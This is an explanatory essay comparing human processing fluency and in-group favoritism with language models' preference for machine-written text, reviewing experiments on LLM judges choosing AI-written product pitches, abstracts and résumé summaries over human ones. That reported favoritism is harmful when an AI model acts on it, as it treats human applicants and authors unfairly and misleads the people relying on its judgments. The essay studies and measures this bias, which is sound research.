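# Processing fluency and minimal-group effects in people as analogies for language models' favoritism toward machines

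## The two human effects, machine favoritism, and how to test an analogy

People tend to like and believe what they find familiar and easy to take in. They also tend to favor members of their own group, even when the group has no meaning beyond its name. Psychologists have studied both tendencies for more than fifty years. More recently, researchers have found behavior that looks similar in large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. In some tests, models choose machine-written text more often than people do, and in some settings they treat a partner better when it is labeled as their own kind. This similarity doesn't by itself show that the human explanations apply to the models.

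### Familiarity and group membership in people

*Processing fluency* is the ease with which a person perceives, reads or recalls something, and the feeling of that ease. Clear print and repetition both increase it. Suppose a radio station plays the same toothpaste advertisement every morning. After a few weeks, a listener likes the jingle more. Psychologists call this the *mere exposure effect*, in which people come to like something more after encountering it repeatedly. She may also find it more believable that the toothpaste halves tooth decay, although she has learned nothing new about teeth. This is the *illusory truth effect*, in which repetition makes a statement seem truer. The psychology paper *Judging Truth* attributes this effect to people interpreting the feeling of ease as evidence that a claim is true.

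*In-group favoritism* means giving members of one's own group more, or rating them higher, than members of another group. It often has obvious causes, such as old friendships or a rivalry over money. A *minimal group* is formed on an arbitrary or trivial basis, with no history, contact or conflict of interest. An office quiz comes close when the host assigns staff to tables by drawing numbers from a hat. An hour later, the people at table four vote for their own table's team name as the funniest, and they lose nothing by doing so. Favoritism is more informative when the person deciding has a *stake*, meaning she must give up something real, such as points she could have kept for herself.

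### How a language model scores words

A language model predicts the next word in a text. Given the words so far, it assigns a probability to every word that could come next, and these probabilities add up to one. Real models work with tokens, which are words or pieces of words, but the arithmetic is the same. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *N-gram Language Models*, give the example "The water of Walden Pond is so beautifully", where *blue*, *green* and *clear* are likely next words and *refrigerator* is not. To write a text, a model picks a next word according to the probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats.

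The *surprisal* of a word is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives it in its context:

surprisal = −log p

With natural logarithms, a word to which the model assigns probability 1 has a surprisal of 0, a word at probability 0.5 has 0.69, and a word at 0.1 has 2.30. The probability of a whole text is the product of its words' probabilities, which becomes too small for a computer to handle when the text is long. Adding the words' surprisals avoids this problem.

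*Perplexity* turns the surprisals of a text into one number that does not depend on the text's length:

perplexity = exp(average surprisal)

If a model gives the four words of a text the probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the surprisals are 0.69, 1.39, 0.69 and 1.39. Their average is 1.04, so the perplexity is exp(1.04), or about 2.8. If the model gives each word a probability of 0.1, every surprisal is 2.30 and the perplexity is 10. A perplexity of 10 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to pick among ten equally likely words, while 2.8 is equivalent to fewer than three. Low perplexity therefore means that the model expected the text.

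How predictable a text is depends on the model scoring it. Jurafsky and Martin scored the same 1.5 million words of the *Wall Street Journal* with three simple models. The perplexity was 962 for a model that used only how common each word is, 170 for one that also used the preceding word, and 109 for one that used the preceding two. A claim that machine-written text has low perplexity therefore needs to specify the model. There is good reason to expect low perplexity when a model scores its own output, since a model that picks words by their probability will mostly produce text to which it gives a high probability. Whether another company's model also gives that text low perplexity has to be measured, and perplexities from two models are comparable only if the models share a vocabulary.

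Psychologists define processing fluency as including a feeling. Perplexity, which looks like its natural counterpart in language models, is a number that a researcher can calculate for any model, even one that makes no judgments. A text's low perplexity therefore doesn't by itself show that the model uses perplexity when it judges how good the text is.

### Style, true author and label

Much of the evidence on models comes from *LLM judges*, large language models that score texts or choose between them. Researchers use them because human graders are slow and expensive. Two biases recur in this evidence. *Self-preference* is a model's tendency to rate its own outputs above equally good outputs from other sources. *AI–AI bias* is a model's tendency to choose items described in machine-written text more often than people do, for instance when picking between two products based on their sales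 pitches.

Neither name specifies what the model responds to. It may favor a text's style (its word choice, rhythm and layout), and a person who wrote in the same style would benefit too. It may favor the true author, in which case the preference would remain when style and quality are equal. Or it may respond to a label. A *label effect* is a change in judgment caused only by what the judge is told about an author's or partner's identity, and a false label can produce it as readily as a true one.

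Experimenters can test the effects of style and label separately. One method keeps the author the same and changes the style. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeats a test by Mahbub and Feng, who replaced words with synonyms and paraphrased answers to see whether self-preference would persist. Another method keeps the text the same and changes the label. *The human-authorship halo* (2025) compares how people and AI systems judge literary style when passages have no author labels, true labels or false labels. Because the passages are the same, the difference between the true-label and false-label results measures the bias.

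Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, went further and removed style altogether by having models select items instead of writing prose. They gave ten models a fixed list of 200 one-sentence story ingredients and had each model pick the 20 most useful ones, 30 times. The choices still differed enough between models that a simple classifier matched half of the sets to the right model, compared with a tenth expected by guessing. The ten models then scored the sets on a scale from 1 to 7.

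Without labels, seven of the ten models gave their own sets a higher average. Much of that was deserved, since the models with the largest advantage also did well with other judges. Chae and colleagues controlled for the quality of the sets and the strictness of the judges, and dropped two judges that gave nearly everything the same marks. The estimated self-preference was then 0.003 points on average, though individual judges differed widely and some may still have favored their own sets. When the researchers added labels, sets labeled "your own selection" averaged 4.92 when the label was true and 4.91 when it was false. Sets labeled as the work of "another language model" averaged 4.48 when the label was true and 4.50 when it was false. The label changed the score by about 0.4 points, while the true author made almost no difference. The experiment had removed the prose, so it doesn't show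 how the same judges would treat each other's writing.

Processing fluency bears on style, because style strongly affects how easy a text is to read or predict. Minimal groups bear on labels, because people in such a group know nothing about one another except the group's name. Neither effect corresponds directly to true authorship, because a judge cannot see who wrote an unlabeled text and has to go by cues within it. If a judge favors its own work, the text may be better, or it may be unusually predictable for that judge, which would be a case of fluency. The judge may also recognize the text as its own and favor it for that reason, which would be closer to group favoritism.

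Labels also pose a complication because they can carry information. Someone who rates a bridge design higher after hearing that an engineer drew it may simply be making a reasonable assumption that engineers know about bridges, without being fond of engineers. Chae and colleagues avoided naming particular models for the same reason, since a name might convey the model's reputation.

### Four levels of an analogy

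An argument from analogy starts with two systems that are alike in known respects and concludes that they are alike in a further one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes a successful case. In 1934 the pharmacologist Schaumann noticed that a synthetic compound made the tails of mice curl into an S, which only morphine had done before. He guessed that the compound might share morphine's narcotic effects, and later tests on animals and people showed that it was an effective painkiller. Another analogy failed. Some nineteenth-century physicists thought of atoms as tuning forks and searched the light that atoms give off for the frequency patterns of a vibrating body, but quantum theory later explained that light in an entirely different way. The first resemblance alone was not enough to tell which analogy was good.

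*Analogy* (Gentner, 2025) defines analogy by shared relations. The parts of two systems may have nothing in common, as long as they are related to one another in the same way. A brain and a computer program can therefore be analogous despite their different materials. But two processes that begin and end similarly still fail this test if the causal relations within them differ.

The comparison between people and language models can hold or fail at four levels. The *trigger* sets off the effect, and the *response* is what the person or model then does. *Moderators* are conditions that strengthen or weaken the effect. The *inner process* is whatever leads from trigger to response.

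| Level | Fluency in people and in models | Group favoritism in people and in models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trigger | Is a low-perplexity text to a model what a familiar or clearly printed one is to a reader? | Is the label "AI" as empty as a number drawn from a hat? |
| Response | Does the model rate the text higher, or judge it truer? | Does the model give more to its own kind? |
| Moderators | Does the effect shrink when something else explains the ease? | Does it grow when the members depend on one another? |
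| Inner process | Does anything in the model do the work of a feeling of ease? | Does anything in the model do the work of belonging to a group? |

Even the trigger is hard to match, because "human" and "AI" are not arbitrary categories, and a model's training data includes a great deal about how the two differ. The data probably also describes the psychology experiments themselves. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)* warns that a test that is reasonably valid for people can rest on assumptions that fail for AI systems, which may pass it by memorization or shortcuts.

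Most published comparisons examine only responses, and a matching response is weak evidence of a matching process. Taylor, Bastos and colleagues (2022), in *The signature-testing approach to mapping biological and artificial intelligences*, call this a many-to-one mapping problem, because several different processes can produce the same behavior. They recommend looking for signatures (characteristic errors, biases and other patterns) and giving less weight to success at the task. Linguists have had much the same argument. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (2026) replies to commentators, some of whom use David Marr's distinction between what a system computes and how it computes it to object that a match in the first does not establish a match in the second.

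*Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (Sun, Shleifer and Belinkov, 2026) examined both what models choose and how much they attend to quality and price. Twelve models chose between a standard and a premium version of everyday products, after a short cue that made the purchase sound like a treat or a routine replacement. Every model chose the premium version more often after the treat cues, and the average model did so more than twice as often. People lean the same way, and the theory tested in the paper says this is because a treat makes them attend more to quality and less to price. The researchers could measure both shifts in ten of the models. Both went in the human direction in only 26% of the combinations of model and cue, and both went the opposite way in 12%. In the rest, only one matched.

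Sun and colleagues conclude that different behavior implies different mechanisms, but that similar behavior does not imply a shared one. The first claim is a little strong for their data, because they compared the models with a theory and with earlier studies of people, and never put the same questions to a human group. Both claims are sound when models and people take the same test.

Language models can also pick up human-like bias by copying it from descriptions of people, which has no obvious counterpart in the human experiments. In *Mimicry Without Understanding*, Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026) told two models from 2024, GPT-4o and a version of Qwen, about two invented currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas. One version of the prompt included the statement that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. This doesn't show that people favor Tenits, since the currencies are equal in value and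 12 is more than 11. The models still leaned toward Tenits in their own choices. In another experiment, the models read summaries of research on loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. They showed more loss aversion when the summary described a stronger effect. A model that favors its own group might likewise be repeating what it has read about people who favor theirs.

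Moderators help to tell such explanations apart, because a copy of a human effect often fails to reproduce them. *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings* (2026) examined how mental load interacts with bias. Models told to act like people, with no mention of biases, mostly failed to reproduce the human pattern. They came closer when the prompt explicitly mentioned the biases, which suggests that a model can reproduce a moderator too, once it has the right description. Training can have a similar effect. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), features of how participants approached a task separated people from AI agents even when their scores were comparable. Training on some of those features made the models look more human, but the gain was smaller for features left out of the training and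 largely disappeared on other tasks. A match on a moderator is therefore stronger evidence for the analogy when the model is unlikely to have learned about that moderator.

A moderator can also match for the wrong reason. The copied preference for Tenits weakened as it became more expensive to act on, just as a genuine preference might. Yechiam and Tarabeih had already considered that a model might copy people freely when copying costs nothing and hold back when it loses money. To identify the inner process, researchers will probably have to examine and alter the model's internals.

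How closely the human and machine processes match matters most when choosing remedies. Hiding the label from a judge removes any label effect, whatever its cause, but leaves a preference for style untouched. Other remedies work only if a particular process is involved. A reader who realizes that a text feels difficult only because it is poorly printed can stop holding the difficulty against the author, because she can now discount the feeling she had misread. Telling a model that a text is predictable because a machine wrote it will help in the same way only if the model's preference depends on something it can also discount.

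Warning a model about a bias may not prevent it. Models given the research summaries that described loss aversion as a bias still showed it. This result may overstate the problem, because the models were instructed to answer using only the information in the summary, which made copying more likely. But if copying is the cause, an instruction that describes in-group favoritism in order to forbid it could lead the model to show it.

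## Experiments in which language models chose machine-written pitches

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, gave language models two unlabeled descriptions of the same item, one written by a person and one by a model, and asked them to choose. In five of the six comparisons that included human judges, the models picked the machine-written description more often than people did.

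### Products, papers and films

The researchers collected 109 products from an e-commerce site, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The human texts were the site's product descriptions, the papers' abstracts and Wikipedia's plot summaries of the films. Five models wrote the competing versions: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and three models that anyone can download, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x22B and Qwen2.5 72B.

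The models worked from different material for products, papers and films. For a product, GPT-4 reduced the human description to a list of features, and the writing model wrote a new description from that list and the product's name. For a paper, the model read the full text without the abstract. The researchers asked it to write about as much as the human abstract, because models otherwise wrote two to three times as much. For a film, the model got only the title and year and relied on what it had learned in training, so its summary could differ from the human one in content as well as wording.

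The same five models then chose between the texts in each pair. The prompts resembled requests a user might make of an assistant, such as recommending one of two products or picking a paper for a literature review. The researchers gave each model every pair twice, with the order swapped, and left out answers that made no clear choice. Thirteen research assistants, six for each kind of item, compared the texts by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with the human ones without knowing who had written which.

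| Item | Author of the machine text | Models chose it | People chose it | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Products | GPT-4 | 89% | 36% | 53 points |
| Papers | GPT-4 | 78% | 61% | 17 points |
| Films | GPT-4 | 70% | 58% | 12 points |
| Products | GPT-3.5 | 66% | 29% | 37 points |
| Papers | GPT-3.5 | 60% | 49% | 11 points |
| Films | GPT-3.5 | 56% | 57% | −1 point |

### Why only the excess over human choices counts as bias

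A machine-written pitch may be better than the human one, in which case an unbiased reader would also choose it more often. Laurito and colleagues therefore treat the rate at which people chose the machine text as a plausible upper limit on the advantage due to quality, and count only the models' excess over that rate as bias. The models chose GPT-4's abstracts 78% of the time and people chose them 61% of the time, which leaves 17 points of possible bias.

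This reasoning depends heavily on the human rate, which comes from only six people per kind of item. They were also assistants hired through a job board, standing in for shoppers and scientists. The researchers call this baseline preliminary. The 12-point gap for films could plausibly disappear with a different group of readers, but the 53-point gap for products is very unlikely to.

The definition also makes the models' bias depend on people's tastes. Models chose GPT-4's product descriptions 39 percentage points more often than an even split. The other 14 points of the gap between models and people arise because people leaned toward the descriptions written by humans. If those people happened to dislike sales copy that sounds like AI, their dislike would count as bias in the models.

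Models also tend to choose whichever option comes first. Llama picked the first product 73% of the time, and GPT-4 did the same with films. Showing each pair in both orders keeps this tendency from favoring either author, but the tendency can still hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues give the example of a model that picks the first item 80% of the time and, in the remaining cases, picks the machine text nine times out of ten. Overall, it would pick the machine text only 58% of the time. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (Żatuchin, 2026) reexamined the original counts and found that order alone decided 40% of the items in the median run for which the data recorded position. The tendency has therefore probably made the models' preference look weaker than it is.

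It is harder to rule out that the models responded to real quality. In *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems*, a letter to the journal, Yu (2025) objected that the human texts might be less polished, and that models trained to communicate effectively might be rewarding effective writing. In *Reply to Yu et al*, Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) answered that experts typically write product descriptions and abstracts, and that the human judges were there to catch such differences in quality. They added that "effective" means little without specifying for whom.

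That reply works well for a shopper who wants an assistant to choose as she would. It is less convincing for a literature review, where a model might detect that one abstract covers a study's methods more fully while a hurried reader misses it. People's choices are an upper limit on quality only if people notice everything worth noticing. But both descriptions concern the same product or paper, so a better description is no reason to think the product or paper itself is better.

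### The same preference in hiring

Xu, Li and Jiang (2025), in *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, tried a more elaborate way to control for quality. They took 2,245 résumés that people had written before language models were widely used, and changed only the executive summary, a short paragraph describing the applicant. Nine models each read the résumés without the summaries and wrote new ones of 30 to 80 words. Each model then compared its own summary with the person's and picked the stronger candidate, without seeing the rest of the résumé.

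The researchers measured bias as the rate at which a model picked its own summary minus the rate at which it picked the person's. A model that picks its own 91% of the time and the person's 9% of the time has a bias of 82 percentage points. Before any adjustment for quality, eight of the nine models had biases of 26 to 98 points.

Xu and colleagues then used a regression to estimate how much authorship mattered after controlling for measurable differences between the texts, including length, tone, the kinds of words used and similarity to the rest of the résumé. Six of the models still had biases of 67 to 82 points, with GPT-4o's the largest. The three smallest models had biases of 28, 12 and about zero points. The study's October 2025 abstract gave a range of 68% to 92%, which the latest version replaces.

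Such measurements can miss what makes a summary persuasive. In an example from the study's appendix, the applicant asks for a customer service job that would suit a "friendly and outgoing attitude". GPT-4-turbo's version mentions a university degree, two languages and top customer satisfaction ratings, all taken from the rest of the résumé. A recruiter who saw only these two summaries would have good reason to prefer GPT-4-turbo's.

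The researchers therefore repeated the experiment with models that only polished the person's summary and were told to keep every fact. The bias shrank but did not disappear. Their regression results correspond to a drop from 82 to about 49 points for GPT-4o, and from 72 to about 64 for DeepSeek-V3. Better-chosen facts may thus account for a good part of GPT-4o's original advantage.

As a more direct check, eighteen people recruited online compared summaries without knowing who or what had written them. GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B consistently chose their own summaries over the human ones, even when these judges thought the human one was better. Only three people judged each combination of sources, at 30 pairs each, so this sample is also small.

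The models did not reliably favor their own summaries over other models', although Xu and colleagues call the bias self-preference. With the regression controls, DeepSeek-V3 preferred its own summaries to GPT-4o's by 12 points, and GPT-4o also preferred DeepSeek-V3's to its own. Llama showed little preference either way. In the main experiment, each model compared human summaries only with its own, so the large bias against human summaries could be a preference for machine-written text in general.

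Żatuchin's reanalysis of the products, papers and films supports the same conclusion. All five models had judged texts by all five, so he could check whether a model favored its own writing more than the other models did. The extra preference was 1.9 percentage points, with a 95% interval from −0.8 to 4.6. Every model chose GPT-4's product descriptions at least 77% of the time. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, which gives him a commercial interest in the question, but others can check his figures against the public data he used.

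Xu and colleagues simulated shortlists in 24 occupations to see how the bias might affect applicants. In each round, a model picked four of ten summaries, which included a human-written and a machine-written version for each of five applicants. The machine versions were 23% to 60% more likely to be shortlisted, depending on the occupation. The gap was widest in business fields such as sales and accounting and narrowest in fields such as agriculture. These figures probably overstate the effect on real applicants, because the simulation used the summaries that models had written from scratch, without the regression controls, and a real recruiter would also look at work history.

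### Tests with newer models

Both studies used models from 2024 or earlier. Researchers have since tested newer ones on other tasks. In *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026), nine models, including Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6, scored cover letters written by eleven models. The study included no human letters, so it cannot show a bias against people. Like the older models, these judges largely agreed on which models had written the better letters for a given candidate, with an average rank correlation of 0.63 (1 would be perfect agreement). The largest average advantage for any writing model fell from 0.45 to 0.12 points on a ten-point scale when the judges also saw the candidate's CV.

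Other experiments did include human authors. Tutone, Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *The Limits of Automatic Evaluation of Creativity in Large Language Models*, collected 100 short stories by people and 100 by models and removed all information about the authors. Human readers rated the two sets similarly, and the machine stories scored clearly higher on only two of eleven qualities, authenticity and elaboration. An LLM judge rated the machine stories higher on all eleven. For creativity, it gave every machine story 5 out of 5, while the human stories averaged 4.90.

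The disagreement was much larger in *LitReview Arena* (2026), which compared literature reviews by people and AI systems. Experts ranked the human drafts first. A Qwen model acting as judge gave the human drafts an Elo rating (the scale used in chess) of 310 for overall usefulness and GPT-5.2's drafts 2,490. Model judges thus still disagree with people when newer systems write the machine texts. None of these experiments repeated Laurito and colleagues' choice between two pitches for the same item, so they do not show whether the gaps in that study have grown or shrunk.

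### Four possible explanations

Models may choose the machine-written texts because they are better. The wording may also be more familiar to a model, meaning closer to what it would predict. Or a model may recognize that a machine wrote the text and favor its own group. Laurito and colleagues also suggest that human prose sometimes carries signs of the writer's race, class or nationality. If models penalize those signs, machine prose benefits from lacking them.

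| Explanation | If no label names the author | If both texts have the same style |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Better writing | The preference remains, and careful human readers share it | It shrinks, but a text with better-chosen facts still wins |
| Familiarity | The preference remains | It disappears |
| Recognition of kin | The preference remains if the model can identify a machine author from the text | It disappears, unless the content reveals the author |
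| No markers of social identity | The preference remains | It disappears if the rewriting also removes the markers |

The experiments on pitches and résumés used no author labels, so labels cannot have caused their results, even though a label can change a model's judgment in other settings. An experiment that gave both texts the same style would be more informative, but three of the explanations predict much the same result, so telling them apart requires other evidence.

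Better writing probably explains some of the models' preference. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), human raters tended to prefer scientific texts that a model had revised, especially for clarity. People also chose GPT-4's abstracts 61% of the time, which fits this explanation. The results for product descriptions and literature reviews do not fit it, because people preferred the human versions and models did not.

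The cover letter results offer some support for the familiarity explanation. Pagan and colleagues measured features such as length, readability and emotional tone, and found that these explained almost as much of the variation in scores as knowing which model had written the letter. The judges therefore seem to have responded mostly to properties of the text rather than to a hidden signature of its author. But they most rewarded similarity to the job advertisement, which an employer might reasonably want too. The researchers also didn't measure how predictable each letter was to each judge, which would test familiarity more directly.

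The kin-recognition explanation depends on whether models can identify machine writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, asked 72 models whether a person or an AI had written a text. GPT-4o was right 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, yet it had the largest bias in the résumé study after the quality controls. This is evidence against recognition as the cause in older models, although a model might respond to cues that it cannot use when asked directly. Claude Fable 5.2 was right 94% of the time. If recognition causes the preference, newer models should have a stronger preference. They may also keep it after rewriting removes differences in style, since Fable 5.2 was even better at telling whether a text's ideas came from a person or an AI.

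Text that a person writes in the style of a machine could help to show whether models favor machine-written pitches because the style is familiar or because they recognize kin. Without a label, the text should do well under either explanation, since its style is familiar and a model could mistake its author for a machine. If the text is truthfully labeled as human-written, it should keep its advantage under the first explanation and lose it under the second.

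The explanation from social identity predicts that human writers lose most when their prose suggests a group that models are biased against. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, sent pairs of résumés with different names to 14 models and found that the direction of racial bias had reversed between model generations. Only one of the 14 favored names associated with White applicants. If bias against marginalized groups produced the preference for machine text, that preference should have weakened in newer models too, unless they respond differently to names than to phrasing. Product descriptions also fit this explanation poorly, because they usually reveal little about who wrote them but produced the largest gap between models and people.

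## Why people like what is familiar and easy to process

The idea that models might favor machine-written text because it is familiar to them comes from research on people. Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968) named the mere exposure effect, and hundreds of later studies have mostly confirmed it. Psychologists still disagree about why the effect occurs, and a comparison with machines depends on the answer.

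### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc first looked at the correlation between how common things are and how much people like them. He gave 100 students 154 pairs of opposites, such as *add* and *subtract*, and asked which word in each pair meant the better thing. In 126 of the pairs, most students chose the word that was more common in print. High-school students likewise preferred common flowers and vegetables to rare ones. But roses may be common because people like them, so he then tested things his participants had never seen.

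In the first experiment, 72 people took part one at a time, supposedly to practice pronouncing foreign words. The experimenter used twelve invented seven-letter words, such as *nansoma*. On each of 86 trials, the participant saw a word on a card for about two seconds, heard the experimenter pronounce it and repeated it. Each word appeared 25, 10, 5, 2, 1 or 0 times, with two words at each frequency. Zajonc then told participants that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked them to guess, on a scale from 0 to 6, whether each meant something bad or good.

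In Zajonc's experiment, people guessed more positive meanings for words they had seen more often. An earlier team had found something similar, but the same words were frequent for every participant, so those words may just have sounded nicer. Zajonc varied which words were frequent for which participants. People who had seen a word at least five times rated it higher than people who had seen it at most twice, and this held for all twelve words.

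The participants had also been practicing saying the words, and a word might seem better once it is easier to say. Zajonc therefore replaced the words with characters that looked Chinese, which people only had to look at. Eleven of the twelve characters showed the effect. In another experiment, he used yearbook photographs of male students from a different university and asked participants how much they might like each man. Nine of the twelve photographs showed the effect.

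Ratings rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two added about as much as going from five to ten. Zajonc used this to explain why two other researchers had found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures make little difference to how people rate a word they have already encountered thousands of times.

### How large the effect is, and when it reverses

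In 1989 Robert Bornstein pooled the experiments from the two decades after Zajonc's paper and found an average correlation of 0.26 between exposure and liking. This is a moderate effect, equivalent to a gap of about half a standard deviation between ratings of familiar and unfamiliar items.

In 2017, Montoya and colleagues pooled 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking typically rose with repeated exposure and then fell. The pattern held for things people saw but not for things they heard. The turning point varies. According to the election study *Headlines win elections*, about ten exposures reliably increase liking, while 30 or more can reverse the effect for some kinds of material.

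Zajonc got his least consistent result with faces, and later work on faces has also been uneven. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes a study that found no mere exposure effect for faces. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based only on their face, but wouldn't feel that way about judging a song.

### From ease to liking

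*Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure* (Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman, 2004) contains the most influential explanation. When something about an object, or about a person's history with it, makes it easier to process, the person finds that ease mildly pleasant. She then mistakes this pleasure for a reaction to the object and concludes that she likes it. The illusory truth effect may involve a similar mistake.

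On this account, anything that makes an object easier to process, not just repetition, should make people like it more, even if they see it only once. Reber, Winkielman and Schwarz (1998) tested this with 109 people in three experiments in *Effects of Perceptual Fluency on Affective Judgments*. In one experiment, people saw slightly degraded pictures of everyday objects, each preceded by a contour that flashed too briefly for them to notice. Participants found a picture prettier when the contour matched it. Other participants recognized the matched pictures faster, which confirmed that the contour had made them easier to process. In the other two experiments, people preferred shapes that stood out more strongly from their background and liked pictures better when they stayed on the screen longer.

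People seem to like strong contrast because it makes things easier to process, rather than for its own sake. In 2001, Reber and Schwarz showed people circles that varied in contrast for between 0.3 and 10 seconds. Contrast affected ratings at the short durations but not at 10 seconds. This suggests a preference for ease, since contrast should stop mattering once people have had plenty of time to look. A liking for contrast itself should have affected ratings at every duration.

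Symmetry gives a similar result. People detect symmetry fastest when the left half of a pattern mirrors the right, more slowly when the top mirrors the bottom, and slowest when the axis is diagonal. Stephen Palmer showed people the same dot patterns in all three orientations, and their ratings of how good the patterns looked followed the same order. Turning a pattern doesn't change how symmetrical it is, so symmetry alone can't explain why the ratings differed.

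### Is ease itself pleasant?

These results show that ease of processing raises ratings, but it might do that without feeling pleasant. Several theories from the 1980s and 1990s treat ease as emotionally neutral. In these theories, a person notices something different about an easy picture and explains it by whatever the experimenter is asking about. If asked how much she likes the picture, she decides that she likes it. The same reasoning implies that she would dislike an easy picture more if the experimenter asked about dislike.

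In the 1998 experiments, people who rated ugliness instead of prettiness found the high-contrast circles less ugly, which counts against the neutral theories. But defenders of those theories argued that dislike and ugliness are unnatural things to rate, so people judge how much they like something and then reverse the answer.

Piotr Winkielman and John Cacioppo tried to address this objection by recording activity in facial muscles. Pleasant reactions tense the cheek muscle used in smiling, and unpleasant ones tense the brow, often too faintly for anyone to see. In the first of two studies in their 2001 paper, *Mind at Ease Puts a Smile on the Face*, 16 students looked at line drawings of things like horses and houses, each shown after a matching or mismatching contour. Half of the students rated only their positive reactions and half only their negative ones.

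Among participants attending to positive reactions, matching contours produced more cheek activity and raised the average rating from 2.19 to 2.46 on a four-point scale. The contours did not affect negative ratings or brow activity. In the second study, 22 students saw drawings for 0.3 to 0.9 seconds. Cheek activity and liking both increased with duration, although no student noticed that the durations differed. In both studies, the cheek responded within about two seconds, well before anyone had to give a rating.

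The timing makes it unlikely that people were smiling because they had already decided on a favorable answer. But the samples are very small. The cheek result in the first study comes from the eight students who attended to positive reactions, and it is barely significant by the usual standard. Their ratings are significant only if the test looks for an effect in one direction. The second study is stronger, particularly on liking, and the fact that two different ways of creating ease gave the same pattern adds support.

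### When people discount the feeling

If people like an object because they mistake the source of a pleasant feeling, they should like it less when they know the true source. Winkielman and Tedra Fazendeiro tested this by showing people pictures after related or unrelated words. A related word, such as "key" before a picture of a lock, makes the picture easier to process, and people normally like it more.

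This time music played in the background. The experimenters told some participants that it might influence how they felt about the pictures. These participants could attribute any pleasant feeling to the music, and the related words no longer increased their liking. The experimenters told others that the music might influence how easily things came to mind, and these participants still liked pictures more when they followed related words. People seem to base their judgment on the pleasant feeling and not directly on the ease, so telling someone that a picture is easy to process may not correct her judgment of it.

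Robert Bornstein and Paul D'Agostino applied a similar idea to repetition. A person who realizes that she has seen a shape many times can attribute the ease of processing it to repetition, and discount that ease when judging how much she likes the shape. People who haven't noticed the repetition can't make this correction, so repetition should increase their liking more. Their 1992 paper, *Stimulus Recognition and the Mere Exposure Effect*, reported larger effects for stimuli that people had perceived without awareness, as Bornstein's meta-analysis had suggested.

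Later evidence supports this claim less well. In *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, Mrkva and Van Boven (2020) cite several newer studies in which the effect was smaller or absent when people were unaware of the exposures. Chenier wrote a dissertation chapter on a failure to find evidence for Bornstein and D'Agostino's model. The music experiment did not depend on hiding anything from the participants, so it supports discounting better than the comparison of noticed and unnoticed repetition does.

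Discounting would also help explain why liking can fall after many exposures. In an experiment by Van den Bergh and Vrana, which Reber and colleagues describe, liking increased up to nine exposures. By 27 exposures, it had risen further when the repetition was hard to notice but fallen when the repetition was obvious. Boredom may also produce this decline, alone or together with discounting.

### Unexpected ease

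Bruce Whittlesea and Lisa Williams argued that ease of processing has the most influence when it is surprising. Your dentist's face produces a feeling of familiarity at the airport but not much of one at the dental office, although it is equally easy to recognize in both places. Invented words such as *hension* also seem familiar, and people rate them as pleasant, presumably because they read more smoothly than people expect of nonsense.

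Surprise may explain why the spacing of repetitions matters. In the experiments in *When twice is better than once*, people liked repeated items more only if other items had come in between. When the same item appeared twice in a row, its ease of processing was no surprise. It is hard to tell surprise from discounting here, because an immediate repetition is also an obvious explanation for the ease.

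People still enjoy some things that they fully expect to be easy to process, such as symmetrical patterns and familiar harmonies. Schwarz suggested that this depends on whether the ease comes from the object itself. Symmetry is part of a pattern, so a person who knows that it causes her pleasure still has reason to say that she likes the pattern. She would not have that reason if she knew that her pleasure came from an experimenter showing her the pattern ten times, because the repetition is not a feature of the pattern. Nobody had tested this suggestion when Reber and colleagues published their review.

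### Rival accounts

Zajonc attributed the effect to fading wariness. New things may be dangerous, so animals and people are cautious at first and relax as repeated encounters bring no harm. On this *uncertainty reduction* account, exposure removes something unpleasant and need not add anything pleasant. He tested it by measuring people's skin conductance, which rises with arousal, while they looked at his invented words. The reaction weakened with repetition and leveled off after seven or eight showings. A word that first appeared on the 67th trial still produced a full reaction, so people had not simply grown tired of the task.

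According to the *amplification* account, ease of processing strengthens whatever a person already feels and has no positive value of its own. It would make a pleasant picture more pleasant and an unpleasant one worse. Albrecht and Carbon defended this view in 2014. In 2020, Landwehr and Eckmann treated it and the view that ease is inherently pleasant as competing accounts of what fluency is.

Mrkva and Van Boven offer a third alternative, *salience*. In a typical experiment, some items stand out because they appear more often than others. People may like these items because they stand out, and standing out should also make people's opinions of them more extreme.

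| Account | What repetition does | What should happen to something a person dislikes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fluency | Makes the thing easier to process, which feels pleasant | She dislikes it a little less |
| Uncertainty reduction | Removes wariness of the unknown | She dislikes it less, if no harm follows |
| Amplification | Strengthens the feeling she already has | She dislikes it more |
| Salience | Makes the thing stand out from its surroundings | Liking and extremity pull her in opposite directions |

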